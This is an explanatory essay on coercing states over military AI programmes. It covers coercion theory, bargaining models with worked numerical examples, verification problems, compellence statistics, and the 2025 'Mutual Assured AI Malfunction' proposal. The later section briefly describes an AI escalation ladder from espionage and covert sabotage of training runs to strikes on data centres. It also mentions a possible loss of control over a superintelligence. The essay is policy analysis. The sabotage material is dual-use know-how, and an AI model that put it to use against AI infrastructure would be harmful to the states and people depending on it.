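# Military coercion against a state's military AI development: threats, limited force, signalling and verification

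## What coercion means and what a military AI programme consists of

Military coercion against a state's military AI development is an outside power's attempt to use threats or limited force to make that state stop, slow or reverse its work on AI for war. Limited force means an attack that its planners deliberately keep small in targets, duration or means while holding more force in reserve. In 2025 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed that great powers deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Direct precedents are few and recent. Israel has struck drone workshops in Lebanon, and computing centres in Iran and the Gulf came under attack in the Iran war of 2026.

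There is a longer record of attempts to stop nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Those cases raise the same questions about how the coercing state communicated its threat and the threat's limits, how anyone could check what the programme was and what force did to it, and whose bargaining position was stronger afterwards. The comparison is limited because a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and take special plants to make, while AI has no such single ingredient. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, follows the political scientist Michael Horowitz in likening AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology that contributes to many other capabilities and is not a weapon by itself.

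### Coercion and brute force

Most of the vocabulary of coercion comes from *Arms and Influence* (1966), by the American economist Thomas Schelling. Its opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, distinguishes taking what you want from making someone give it to you. Brute force takes or destroys a thing without needing the target's consent, and only opposing strength can stop it. Coercion uses threats or limited harm to make another government choose to change its behaviour. It works only if some of the harm is still to come and the target has a way to avoid it.

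Coercion can take the form of deterrence, which uses threats to prevent an action, or compellence, Schelling's term for using threats to make a state stop or undo one. A state can deter by laying a minefield and waiting. "The Art of Commitment", the second chapter of Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, explains that compelling takes more work, because the coercing state usually has to start an action it can sustain and set a deadline. The deadline must give the target enough time to comply, but not so much that it can ignore the demand. Compellence is also harder to give in to, because a government that shuts a working laboratory under bombardment has visibly yielded, while one that never builds a weapon can deny that it was responding to a threat.

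Schelling considered threats meant to stop something the target is already doing closer to compellence than to deterrence. Most demands on a military AI programme would involve threats of this kind, since the major military powers already have such programmes.

Bombing a drone factory can be coercion, brute force or both, because the difference, Schelling wrote, is "as often in the intent as in the instrument". An attacker that only wants to eliminate the factory's output, and would bomb it whatever the government offered, is using brute force. If the attacker instead hits one of the factory's five halls and makes it known that it will spare the other four if production stops, the raid is coercive because the damage shows what refusal would bring. The raid may also be brute force, since the attacker keeps the military benefit of one ruined hall even if the government refuses.

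The physical damage looks the same in each case. A government that mistakes a coercive raid for the start of a campaign of destruction has no reason to comply, and some reason to hide what is left or speed up its work. The people being bombed may also react differently from their leaders. Schelling's example was London in 1940, where the raids were pure violence against Londoners, but to Churchill's government they were a source of inefficiency, and a few casualties were not going to change its decisions. Engineers might likewise leave a bombed laboratory while the ministry that pays them continues the programme.

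### Punishment and denial

A coercing state can threaten to hurt the target (punishment) or to make its plan fail (denial). Biddle's *Coercion Theory* (2020) gives an air strike on a place the target values as an example of punishment. The place need not be connected to the dispute. Under denial, the target gives up because it no longer expects its plan to succeed.

The best-known evidence on whether denial or punishment works better comes from Pape's study of 40 strategic air campaigns between the First World War and the Gulf War of 1991, whose results he restated in *Hammer and Anvil* (2022). Coercion most often succeeded through denial, and punishing civilians rarely if ever worked. Even successful coercion usually took nearly as long, and cost nearly as much, as fighting to a finish.

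Whether denial is possible depends on what the target is trying to do. Pape's clearest example is Vietnam. American bombing from 1965 to 1968 failed to make North Vietnam end its insurgency in the South, but a very similar campaign in 1972 had at least modest success. By then the North had moved from guerrilla war to a conventional invasion, which aircraft and South Vietnamese troops together could stop.

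Pape's cases are mostly wars over territory, so the result should be applied to weapons programmes with some caution. Denial against a weapons programme would mean convincing a government that an attacker will destroy whatever it builds before the investment yields a benefit. This overlaps with brute force, because the raids that persuade the government also destroy what it has built. Whether the raids also count as successful coercion depends on whether the government then drops the plan or rebuilds. Rebuilding a programme after an attack or a dismantling is called reconstitution, and how easy it is depends heavily on which parts the attacker hit.

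### Demand, threat and assurance

Every coercive attempt has three components, according to *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025), a study of threats against the nuclear programmes of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. The coercing state threatens a punishment, demands some behaviour, and assures the target, explicitly or implicitly, that it will not carry out the punishment if the target complies.

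The target has to know what would satisfy the demand. Schelling contrasted two American attempts at coercion. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States wanted Soviet missiles off the island. The Soviet Union could remove them, it was fairly clear how quickly, and there were reasonable ways to check. When the United States bombed North Vietnam from 1965, it may not have known how much control Hanoi had over the guerrillas in the South, so it may have been demanding a result without knowing which actions would produce it. Schelling also thought vagueness could be useful, because a government can meet a vague or private demand with less embarrassment. But such demands make verification harder, where verification means checking whether a state's actions match what it declared or what was demanded of it.

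In this respect, AI development looks more like Vietnam than Cuba. Lonergan doubts that a state could make a clear threat against developing a future superintelligent system when it cannot describe the system concretely or name reliable signs that a rival is close to building it. She thinks deterring particular uses of military AI is more feasible.

The threat must also be believable, which requires both the means to carry it out and evident willingness to do so. States try to show willingness through costly signals, acts they would be unlikely to take if they were bluffing. Most writing on coercion has concentrated on credibility, but the record suggests that credibility is not enough. Pauly collects counts in which American threats succeeded 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time, depending on the method, and in which stronger states achieved their compellent aims in 36 per cent of cases. Biddle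 cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, whose review of five studies found that compellence succeeded about 35 per cent of the time. The success rate of deterrence cannot be measured as reliably, because deterrence succeeds when the target does not act.

Such threats often lack an assurance, a believable promise that the target will be spared if it complies. A target that expects to be attacked anyway gains nothing by complying. Pauly describes an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps that make a threat more credible make the promise of restraint less credible. A target may also fear that the coercing state will make further demands, that another enemy will strike regardless, or that its concessions will reveal things the coercing state did not know. This last fear fits AI rather well, because a state that opens a computing centre to prove it has stopped one military project also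 reveals who works there and what else the machines run. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) traces the credibility of an assurance to the coercing state's power and its reputation for restraint, and a state cannot easily build such a reputation during a crisis.

### The parts of a military AI programme

A demand to "stop the programme" assumes a programme with edges. Militaries use AI to sift intelligence, advise commanders, guide weapons, and attack or defend computer networks, and the same inputs can serve all of these. Lonergan lists algorithms, data and computing power. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a Harvard study-group paper, add skilled people. Once training is finished, the algorithm's useful form is its model weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training has set and that make up the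 working model. Electricity, factories and the weapons themselves complete the list. In general terms the parts differ like this:

| Part | Can outsiders see it? | Can force destroy it? | How readily can the state replace or copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Partly, through publications and hiring | An attack can kill or scatter people, many of them civilians | Slowly, since expertise takes years to build |
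| Data | Hardly | Only where every copy is within reach | Copies are easy; fresh battlefield data takes time to gather |
| Model weights | No | Only where every copy is within reach | Copying is quick; training again from nothing needs chips, data and time |
| Chips and computing centres | Large buildings, usually; the work inside them, no | Yes | Slowly, and advanced chips depend on foreign suppliers for most states |
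| Power supply | Large plants and lines, yes | Yes | From days to many months, depending on the equipment; generators can cover some of the gap |
| Weapons factories | Large ones, yes; small workshops look like any other | Yes | Small workshops can move; specialised machinery takes longer |
| Fielded weapons | Partly, on parade or in use | Yes, where the attacker can find them | As fast as factories can build them |

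Force does the most damage to heavy, expensive equipment and the least to files a person can carry away on a drive. Destroying a large computing centre would delay the training of the next model, perhaps seriously, but the present model would stay in service wherever a copy and enough chips to run it survived. Lonergan therefore suggests that credible threats against energy, data centres and access to advanced chips might still influence a rival, even if deterring AI development itself is hard.

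Replacement also depends on what a state can get from abroad. Mishra and colleagues point out that high initial costs and export controls on the most advanced hardware keep smaller states from building their own national models. The same controls would slow a government that had to replace bombed chips. But leading AI companies have dropped their earlier bans on military use, so smaller states can license commercial models. A state that runs a licensed model on rented machines in another country has little at home for an attacker to hit. Private companies also hold much of the expertise and infrastructure, so an attack on "military AI" may destroy the property of a company that also serves hospitals and banks, and a threat may have to influence that company as well as the government.

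Damage assessment, the estimate of what a strike destroyed and how long repair will take, is therefore more reliable for buildings than for model weights. Overhead photographs can show a collapsed roof, but not whether someone had copied the weights to another site the week before.

A drone with target-recognition software carries a camera and a small chip, which runs a model trained on labelled images to tell a tank from a tractor. A satellite may well find the sizeable factory that makes the airframes, and bombing the factory would stop production there for a while. But the software is a file that engineers can keep on a laptop, send to a second workshop and, with some adaptation, install in a different airframe.

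They can also change the drone without touching the factory. Suppose that it at first picks out possible targets and waits for an operator to approve each one. An update that removes the wait turns it into an autonomous weapon, one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The drone looks the same from the outside, so an inspector who counted the airframes before the update would still have the right number afterwards but would not know what kind of weapon they were. Other states can see whether a government has obeyed a demand to close a factory, as they could with the Cuban demand, but not whether it has kept a human in control. Even a government that honestly removed the autonomous feature could put it back later. This can create a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have both the power and the motive to break it.

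### The law on starting force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids member states to threaten or use force against another state's territory or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's aims. Because the ban covers threats, a coercive threat to bomb a computing centre can be unlawful even if it is never carried out. The Charter allows force that the Security Council has authorised. Article 51 also preserves the inherent right of individual or collective self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace. A state that relies on this right must immediately report its measures to the Council.

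Developing a weapon is not an armed attack, so the legal case for striking a weapons programme usually depends on how early a state may act in self-defence. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the United States Air Force, distinguishes two kinds of first strike. A pre-emptive strike responds to an attack that the striking state believes is imminent, and RAND's example is Israel's strike on Egypt in 1967. A preventive strike aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger when no attack is imminent. RAND's examples are Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak nuclear facility in Iraq and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. According to RAND, international law accepts truly pre-emptive attacks as self-defence but usually does not accept preventive ones. This simplifies the legal debate, because some lawyers read the UN Charter's phrase "if an armed attack occurs" literally and reject pre-emption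 too. Governments also blur the distinction. The American National Security Strategy of 2002 used "preemptive" for strikes against threats that were not yet imminent.

By these definitions, an attack on a rival's AI laboratory or half-built drone factory would nearly always be preventive. RAND bases the decision to strike first on two estimates: how certain the rival is to attack otherwise, and how much better off the striking state would be if it moved first. The first estimate is especially unreliable for AI, because the same computing centre can train a translation tool or a targeting system. Once two states are at war, the law of armed conflict governs which targets they may hit. A factory for military drones can be a lawful target, but a commercial data centre is lawful to attack only if its use contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military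 advantage.

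## How threats and strikes change a bargain: a worked example

Political scientists often analyse threats and limited attacks with the bargaining theory of war, which starts from the premise that war destroys lives and wealth. If two governments could foresee how a war between them would end, both would do better to agree to that outcome without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why they sometimes fail to reach such an agreement.

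He imagines two players who have to divide $100. If they cannot agree, they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each player, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. The same holds for states if their leaders do not enjoy gambling and can divide the thing in dispute somehow. If one state would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost it c and its opponent d, both prefer any peaceful division that gives the first state between p − c and p + d. The width of this range is c + d, the combined cost of the war.

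Fearon found two main reasons why states may still fight. One is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has a motive to misrepresent them. If both players in the $100 game feel sure of winning, each holds out for $80 and no split can satisfy them. Talking may not correct their estimates. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own chances at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russians, because they had no reason to believe its claims and revealing its plans would have made winning harder. A state whose targeting software is better than outsiders think has a similar problem, because a convincing demonstration would help its rival prepare.

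The other reason is the commitment problem, which is especially important for weapons programmes because they change how strong the two sides will be later.

### When the rival cannot promise enough

Suppose a coercer and a rival dispute a stretch of sea worth 1 a year to whoever controls it. (The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.) If the coercer goes to war now, it has a 60 per cent chance of winning the sea for good, so war is worth 0.6 a year to it, minus a one-off cost of 0.1. But the rival is a year away from completing a fleet of AI-guided naval drones. Once the fleet is ready, the coercer's chance of winning falls to 35 per cent, and war is worth only 0.35 a year to it, minus the one-off cost.

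If the sea stays valuable for five years, war now gives the coercer 5 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 2.9. To avert the attack, the rival can offer the whole sea for the first year, which is worth 1. From the second year the rival has its drones and needs to concede only what the coercer could then get by fighting, which is 4 × 0.35 − 0.1 = 1.3. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 1.3 = 2.3 to the coercer, so it attacks.

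This leaves both sides worse off. If the rival could commit to leaving the coercer 0.6 of the sea every year, the coercer would get 3.0 instead of 2.9, and the rival would get 2.0 instead of 1.9, assuming that war also reduces the rival's total by 0.1. But the coercer knows that the rival would gain by breaking the promise in the second year.

| How long the sea stays valuable | War now | Best peace the coercer can count on | Can a deal hold? |
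|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 1.1 | 1 + (0.35 − 0.1) = 1.25 | Yes |
| Three years | 1.7 | 1 + (0.7 − 0.1) = 1.6 | No, narrowly |
| Five years | 2.9 | 1 + (1.4 − 0.1) = 2.3 | No |

Over two years, the coercer can accept a bad second year because the rival has conceded everything in the first, but over five years, one good year cannot make up for four bad ones.

The table assumes that the rival drives the hardest possible bargain once it is stronger. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derived a condition for war that does not require this assumption. War follows when the amount a rising state can secure by fighting grows, from one period to the next, by more than peace would save. In the five-year example, the rival could secure 1.9 by fighting now and 2.5 by fighting next year. That increase of 0.6 exceeds the 0.2 in combined war costs that peace would save. Even if the rival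 handed over everything it could credibly promise, the coercer would get 2.5, less than the 2.9 it expects from war. In the three-year example, though, a generous rival could avert the war that the table predicts.

Powell also considered prizes that cannot be divided, which Fearon had treated as a possible third cause of war. Two states could draw lots for such a prize, with each given the same chance of winning it as in a war, and avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser may not honour the draw, which is again a commitment problem.

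The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the coercer's 60 per cent chance fell by only five points a year, peace over five years would be worth up to 1 + (4 × 0.55 − 0.1) = 3.1, and the rival could offer enough to prevent the attack. In the model, a government therefore has little reason to attack if military AI improves an armed force bit by bit, as electricity did. It has a strong reason if AI would give one state a sudden lead, provided the government believes that the leap is coming and that an attack can stop it.

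The coercer in the example attacks because of the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion. Fearon reads German policy in 1914 partly in this way. German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans, and no one could have enforced a Russian promise of restraint once Russia had the power to ignore it. He doubts that this reasoning alone caused the war, since the same leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. The model explains why a dispute is dangerous but poorly predicts which disputes end in war. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

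Fearon's analysis suggests that a rising state may gain by limiting its own new strength, because that removes the reason to attack it. The rival might build half the drones, or base them where they cannot reach the disputed waters. This works only if the coercer can see the limit and the rival cannot quickly reverse it. A cap on the number of drones might meet both conditions, but a cap on what their software can do probably would not.

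Giving up the programme can create the same problem in reverse, because a state that hands over its best weapons, or the computing centre that trains them, will be easier to coerce next time. The coercer would have to promise not to exploit this, and that promise may be as hard to believe as the rival's. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he apparently considered necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid.

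### Programmes the coercer cannot see

So far the coercer has known exactly what the rival was building. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, examined what changes when the coercer doesn't know. If the rival has to build openly, the threat of war can keep it from starting. In the five-year example, a rival that openly starts building the drones is attacked and ends up with a total of 1.9, while one that doesn't build them and accepts 0.4 of the sea each year gets 2.0. If the rival can build them in secret, it gets 0.4 in the first year and 2.7 over the next four, for a total of 3.1.

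The coercer can work this out too, so it may attack on suspicion. Waiting is worth 3.0 to the coercer if there is no secret programme and 1.9 if there is one. War now is worth 2.9 either way, so the coercer does better to attack if it thinks the chance of a secret programme is above one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. Few real governments would go to war on such odds. The threshold is this low mainly because the coercer loses only 0.1 by fighting in this example. If it lost 0.5, the threshold would be one in three. Debs and Monteiro applied their theory to the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, in which a powerful state attacked a much weaker one on ambiguous evidence of weapons programmes.

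Intelligence can prevent such a war only if it is good enough that finding nothing brings the coercer's suspicion below the threshold for attack, here 9 per cent. Suppose the coercer begins with a 30 per cent suspicion and its agencies never raise false alarms. If they would detect a real programme seven times in ten and find nothing, the suspicion falls to 11 per cent and the coercer still attacks. If they would detect it eight times in ten, the suspicion falls to 8 per cent and the coercer holds back. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the Unknown Weapons of a Potential Bomb Builder*, study how the attacker's intelligence affects both sides' choices. Satellites would probably miss model weights or drone software, so finding nothing is weak evidence that a state lacks them.

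Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, consider the spread of new military technologies more generally. When one side already has the technology, they expect war to be more likely if the other side's acquisition of it would cause a large, likely and lasting shift in power. The size, likelihood and duration of such a shift are all hard to estimate for AI, because rivals may copy an advance within months and an impressive laboratory result may not work in the field.

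### What a limited strike is worth

Suppose that allies or voters rule out a full war, and the coercer considers a single strike on the rival's drone yards and computing centre. The strike costs 0.3, including munitions, retaliation and diplomatic damage. This is a new assumption, set higher than the 0.1 used above for a whole war to make the decision close. The strike succeeds with probability 0.7. If it does, it delays the drones by two years, and each year of delay is worth 0.25, the difference between a position worth 0.6 and one worth 0.35. The expected gain is 0.7 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.35, slightly more than the cost.

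Afterwards the coercer has to find out whether the strike worked. Its analysts report severe damage with probability 0.9 if the strike succeeded and 0.4 if it failed, since a failed strike can still cause visible damage. Out of 100 strikes, 70 would succeed, and the analysts would report severe damage after 63 of them. The other 30 would fail, but the analysts would still report severe damage after 12. That leaves 25 strikes without a report of severe damage, and 18 of those would be failures. So if the analysts do not report severe damage, the probability that the strike failed is 18/25, or 0.72.

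A second strike helps only if the first one failed. If it has the same chance of success, it is worth 0.35 multiplied by the probability that the first strike failed:

| What the coercer learns | Chance that the first strike failed | Value of a second strike | Worth the 0.3 it costs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts report severe damage | 0.16 | 0.056 | No |
| Analysts do not report severe damage | 0.72 | 0.252 | No |
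| Inspectors confirm that the programme survived | 1 | 0.35 | Yes |

The coercer never strikes again based on its own analysts' reports alone, even when it thinks the first strike probably failed. It would strike again if inspectors confirmed the failure, so a state whose programme survived has good reason to keep inspectors out.

But a refusal is also evidence. If every state whose programme was destroyed let inspectors in, perhaps to get sanctions lifted, then only states with something left would refuse. The coercer would take a refusal as confirmation that part of the programme had survived and strike again, so refusing would not protect any state.

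Refusing inspections hides whether a state has anything left only if some states with nothing left also refuse. They might do so because inspectors' findings could help an attacker choose its next targets, because the government doesn't want to reveal that it is defenceless, or because it wants to keep access to bargain with. This makes Iran's restrictions on nuclear inspectors after the attacks of June 2025 hard to interpret.

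Whether a refusal prompts a second strike depends on how common such reasons are. Before any refusal, the chance that the first strike failed is 0.72. Suppose that a state whose programme survived always refuses inspection. If a quarter of the states whose programmes were destroyed would refuse too, a refusal raises the chance of failure to 0.91. A second strike is then worth 0.319, and the coercer launches it. If half of them would refuse, the chance is 0.84, the strike is worth 0.293 and the coercer does not launch it. The coercer's decision changes at about 43 per cent. So a state that wants to hide a surviving programme by refusing inspection depends on other states, or its own past conduct, to make refusal look normal.

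The calculation probably overstates the value of confirmed failure. If the first strike failed because the machines were too deep underground, or because engineers had copied the model weights elsewhere, a second strike of the same kind has less than a 0.7 chance of success. If that chance were below 0.6, the second strike would not be worth 0.3 even after inspectors had confirmed that the first one failed.

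### Learning from the fighting

A strike also shows the rival that the coercer was willing to attack, and shows the coercer how fast the rival repairs the damage and how it retaliates. Powell's *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (2004) analyses bargaining that continues during a war. In what Powell calls screening, a state that does not know how determined its opponent is makes increasingly generous offers. Opponents that are less willing to fight settle early, so the state learns from each refusal that it faces a more determined opponent. A coercer might first demand that the rival dismantle its drone programme, then settle for limits verified by inspection after the rival had absorbed two rounds of strikes without giving way.

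Learning does not always bring a settlement closer. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to Germany in the 1930s, partly because they were unsure what Hitler wanted. Powell points out that Britain went to war in 1939 because it had become more confident that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy. He also cites Fearon's later work on civil wars, where both sides usually understand each other's abilities and resolve quite well after a few years but keep fighting. Strikes on a weapons programme could have the same effect. If they show that the rival can rebuild within months and intends to, the coercer learns that the commitment problem is real.

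Leaders also seem to learn more readily about an opponent's will than about its strength. Fearon wrote in 1995 that he knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis concluded they were less likely to win because the other side refused to back down. If so, a target's refusal to yield may persuade the coercer that the target is determined, but not that its programme is hard to destroy.

### Making a threat believable

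A coercer would rather get its way without a strike, so it needs a costly signal to show that its threat is not a bluff. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders tie their hands when they make it costly to back down later, typically with a public commitment that voters or other domestic audiences would punish them for abandoning. They sink costs when they incur the costs up front, for example by mobilising troops.

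Public promises and costly deployments support a threat in different ways. If the strike described above would cost the coercer 0.5 instead of 0.3, attacking would leave it 0.15 worse off, so its threat is a bluff. If its president then promises on television to attack, and breaking that promise would leave it 0.2 worse off, attacking becomes the smaller loss and the threat is no longer a bluff. Sending an aircraft carrier at a cost of 0.1 would not change the later decision if it had no other effect, because the money is gone whether or not the coercer attacks. Sending the carrier is informative only because a government that cared little about the drones would not have paid to do so.

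In practice a carrier also makes an attack easier. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objected that mobilisation sinks costs and ties hands at once, because the state pays for it whether or not war comes and is more likely to win if it does. Bluffing is possible in his model, unlike in models that treat the two signals separately, so the rival cannot take even an expensive deployment as proof that the state is not bluffing.

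Covert sabotage doesn't fit well into either category. A threat that the public never hears of cannot tie a leader's hands at home. Sabotage can show the rival that the coercer is willing to spend money and run risks, but only if the rival realises that an attack caused its training run to fail and works out who was responsible.

### Why weaker states refuse

Even a believable threat from a much stronger state often fails. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) attributes this to the target's concern for its reputation, since giving in may avoid one attack but invite further demands.

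Suppose that the rival would lose 0.2 by giving up the drones and 0.3 from the strikes that would follow a refusal. If it considers only this dispute, it gives in. But if it expects that yielding will bring a second demand of the same size with probability 0.6, its expected loss from giving in is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32, so it refuses. The coercer could still succeed by adding sanctions relief worth 0.05 or by asking for less. In Sechser's model, a coercer that understands the target's worry about future demands will make such an adjustment, but military strength makes that worry harder to judge. A powerful coercer may focus on how small its demand is and how overwhelming its threat is, and not realise that the target is thinking about the next demand.

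Some targets go further and fight wars they expect to lose. Fearon gives Finland and the Chechens as examples of small nations that may fight a much larger power to show that they are hard to subdue.

*Coercion, Survival, and War* offers a simpler explanation, which is that policymakers sometimes make demands so severe that conceding them would endanger the target's survival. A modest payment can compensate a state for a damaged reputation but not for the loss of its main defence. A government that relies on autonomous drones to hold off a larger neighbour may therefore refuse to give them up even if it expects no further demands.

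### The record of compellent threats

The most useful statistical test of these ideas is the dataset in Sechser (2011), *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*. It covers 210 episodes in which one or more states explicitly demanded a material change from another state and threatened military force if it refused. Because several states sometimes threatened together, the episodes include 242 pairs of challenger and target. The target complied in full in 87 episodes, or 41.4 per cent. This is somewhat higher than the rates of about a third or less that Pauly and Biddle report, perhaps because of different definitions of a threat and a success. Most of the episodes involved territory, but 99 included a demand for a change of policy, a category that covers demands to admit weapons inspectors.

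| Circumstances of the threat | Episodes | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger made a show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| Challenger made no show of force | 48 | 12.5% |
| Challenger spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger did not | 47 | 59.6% |
| Challenger had nuclear weapons and the target did not | 33 | 18.2% |
| All other episodes | 177 | 45.8% |
| Democratic challenger | 65 | 40.0% |
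| Non-democratic challenger | 145 | 42.1% |

The first comparison suggests that costly signals work. The last is some evidence against the idea that tying hands works better than sinking costs, because elected leaders should find it easier to tie their hands in public, yet their threats did no better. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox* draws on more than 124,000 archival documents to catalogue American presidents' compellent threats and mobilisations since 1970. Its results cast doubt on whether either kind of signal works, and on theories about reputation and assurances.

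The percentages do not show what would happen if a government changed its behaviour. States choose when to threaten, and a government that mobilises its army probably cares more about the dispute than one that only sends a note. Some of the gap between 50 and 12.5 per cent may therefore reflect how much the challenger had at stake rather than the effect of mobilising. Sechser describes the comparisons as first checks that cannot replace an analysis of several factors at once.

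Selection may also help to explain why stronger challengers did worse. A target that fears a powerful neighbour may give way before anyone issues a threat, so the case never enters the data. The remaining targets already knew how strong the challenger was and decided to resist. Fearon's *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994) argued similarly that signs that a state cares about an ally, such as a formal treaty, can be associated with failed deterrence, because only very determined challengers test them. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, expect nuclear weapons to affect the outcome of a crisis mainly when the two sides had not taken them into account before it began. By their count, nuclear compellence succeeded 30 per cent of the time. *Standoffs*, a study of more than 200 compellent threats, found that states with nuclear weapons succeeded no more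 often than others, and concluded that nuclear threats are usually not credible as a means of coercion because carrying them out would do the challenger too much harm.

The dataset also contains threats that may have been insincere. Sechser uses Austria's 1914 ultimatum to Serbia, which predates the dataset, as an example of a demand that a government hopes the target will reject. Some writers have described the American threat to Iraq in 2003 similarly, as one Washington meant to carry out whatever Iraq did. Sechser keeps such threats in the dataset because the target could not know at the time which ones were insincere. Including them lowers the success rate but shows little about whether a sincere threat would have worked.

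The exclusions matter even more for coercion against AI programmes. Sechser leaves out threats between states already at war, so a demand made between two rounds of bombing would not count. He also leaves out vague and implicit demands, which a government might well use to warn a rival about a technology it cannot define. He counts only demands to change something that already exists, so he treats a warning not to start a programme as deterrence and excludes it.

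## The 2025 proposal to deter rival AI projects by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan for coercing a rival over AI, and the plan depends on the kind of warning that Sechser's dataset leaves out. Superintelligence is AI that would be vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had such AI to itself might design weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might even disable their nuclear forces. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it got that far, and every state, knowing this, would hesitate to start one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), echoing Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each superpower could still destroy the other after absorbing a first strike.

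MAIM covers only part of military AI. Software that helps a drone pick out tanks would presumably not provoke sabotage, and the plan is meant to spare data centres that only run AI services for consumers.

### From a rival's lead to a strike

The argument starts from what a rival would expect if it did nothing. If the leading state kept control of its superintelligence, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, the AI itself might threaten every state, including the leader's allies. Promises would not help much. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, gives the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. This is a more extreme form of the commitment problem in the naval-drone example, because the coercer's chance of winning a war could fall close to zero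 and stay there.

They think the most likely route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months could then become a very large gap in ability. They also think sabotage is feasible. Training the most advanced models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that a state could not easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

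The attacks would follow an escalation ladder, a sequence of steps from mild to severe:

| Step | Effect on the project | What the target is likely to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | None directly; the rival finds out how far the project has got | Nothing, unless it catches the spies |
| Covert sabotage | Slows or spoils the training of a model | Perhaps only that something went wrong |
| Open cyberattack | Disables computer systems | That a rival objects and can reach those systems |
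| Strikes on data centres | Destroy buildings and chips | That the rival will risk a war |
| Wider hostilities | Harm things unrelated to AI | That the dispute is no longer only about AI |

*Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, gives two reasons for escalating gradually. The target has a chance to back down after each step, and the attacker finds out whether a mild attack is enough. Both reasons assume that the target recognises each attack as an attack, which is doubtful for the mildest ones.

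Hendrycks and colleagues regard this standoff as states' default condition and propose measures to keep it from escalating into war. States would explain the escalation ladder to one another so that nobody mistakes an attack on a training run for the start of a general war. They would build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. They would learn to distinguish dangerous projects from acceptable ones, at first mainly through espionage and later through inspections. They would also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals saw the protection as a drastic escalation.

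### Prediction and recommendation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that states will sabotage rivals' bids for dominance, and recommend that states make this mutual vulnerability more stable and rely on it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complained that they could not tell whether the proposal was a prediction or a recommendation. A commenter who defended the proposal under their article conceded that this "could have been clearer". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do say they are not advocating attacks.

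A reader can accept the prediction without the recommendation, or the reverse. A government that believed the prediction but disliked the recommendation would move its data centres into bunkers and threaten to retaliate against sabotage. Someone who liked the recommendation but doubted the prediction would have to make governments more afraid of one another's AI projects than they are now. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's later essay for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists raising China's concern about an AI race as a policy option for people who prefer MAIM.

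He breaks the prediction into three conditions, with the United States as the leader and China as the possible saboteur. First, China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Second, China must attack and delay American development by at least six months. Third, the United States must back down rather than risk a world war. He gives these conditions chances of about 70, 60 and 60 per cent, which multiply to a chance of roughly 25 per cent that all three hold. On the same figures, there is a chance of about 17 per cent that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down, the outcome MAIM's supporters most need to avoid.

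Even if the prediction is correct, people could still disagree about whether to encourage MAIM. Delaney compares three outcomes: a war over AI that goes nuclear, a slowdown negotiated by the United States and China, and an American race to superintelligence that China does not try to stop. How people rank these depends on their views about how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how good a future shared with China would be compared with one dominated by the United States.

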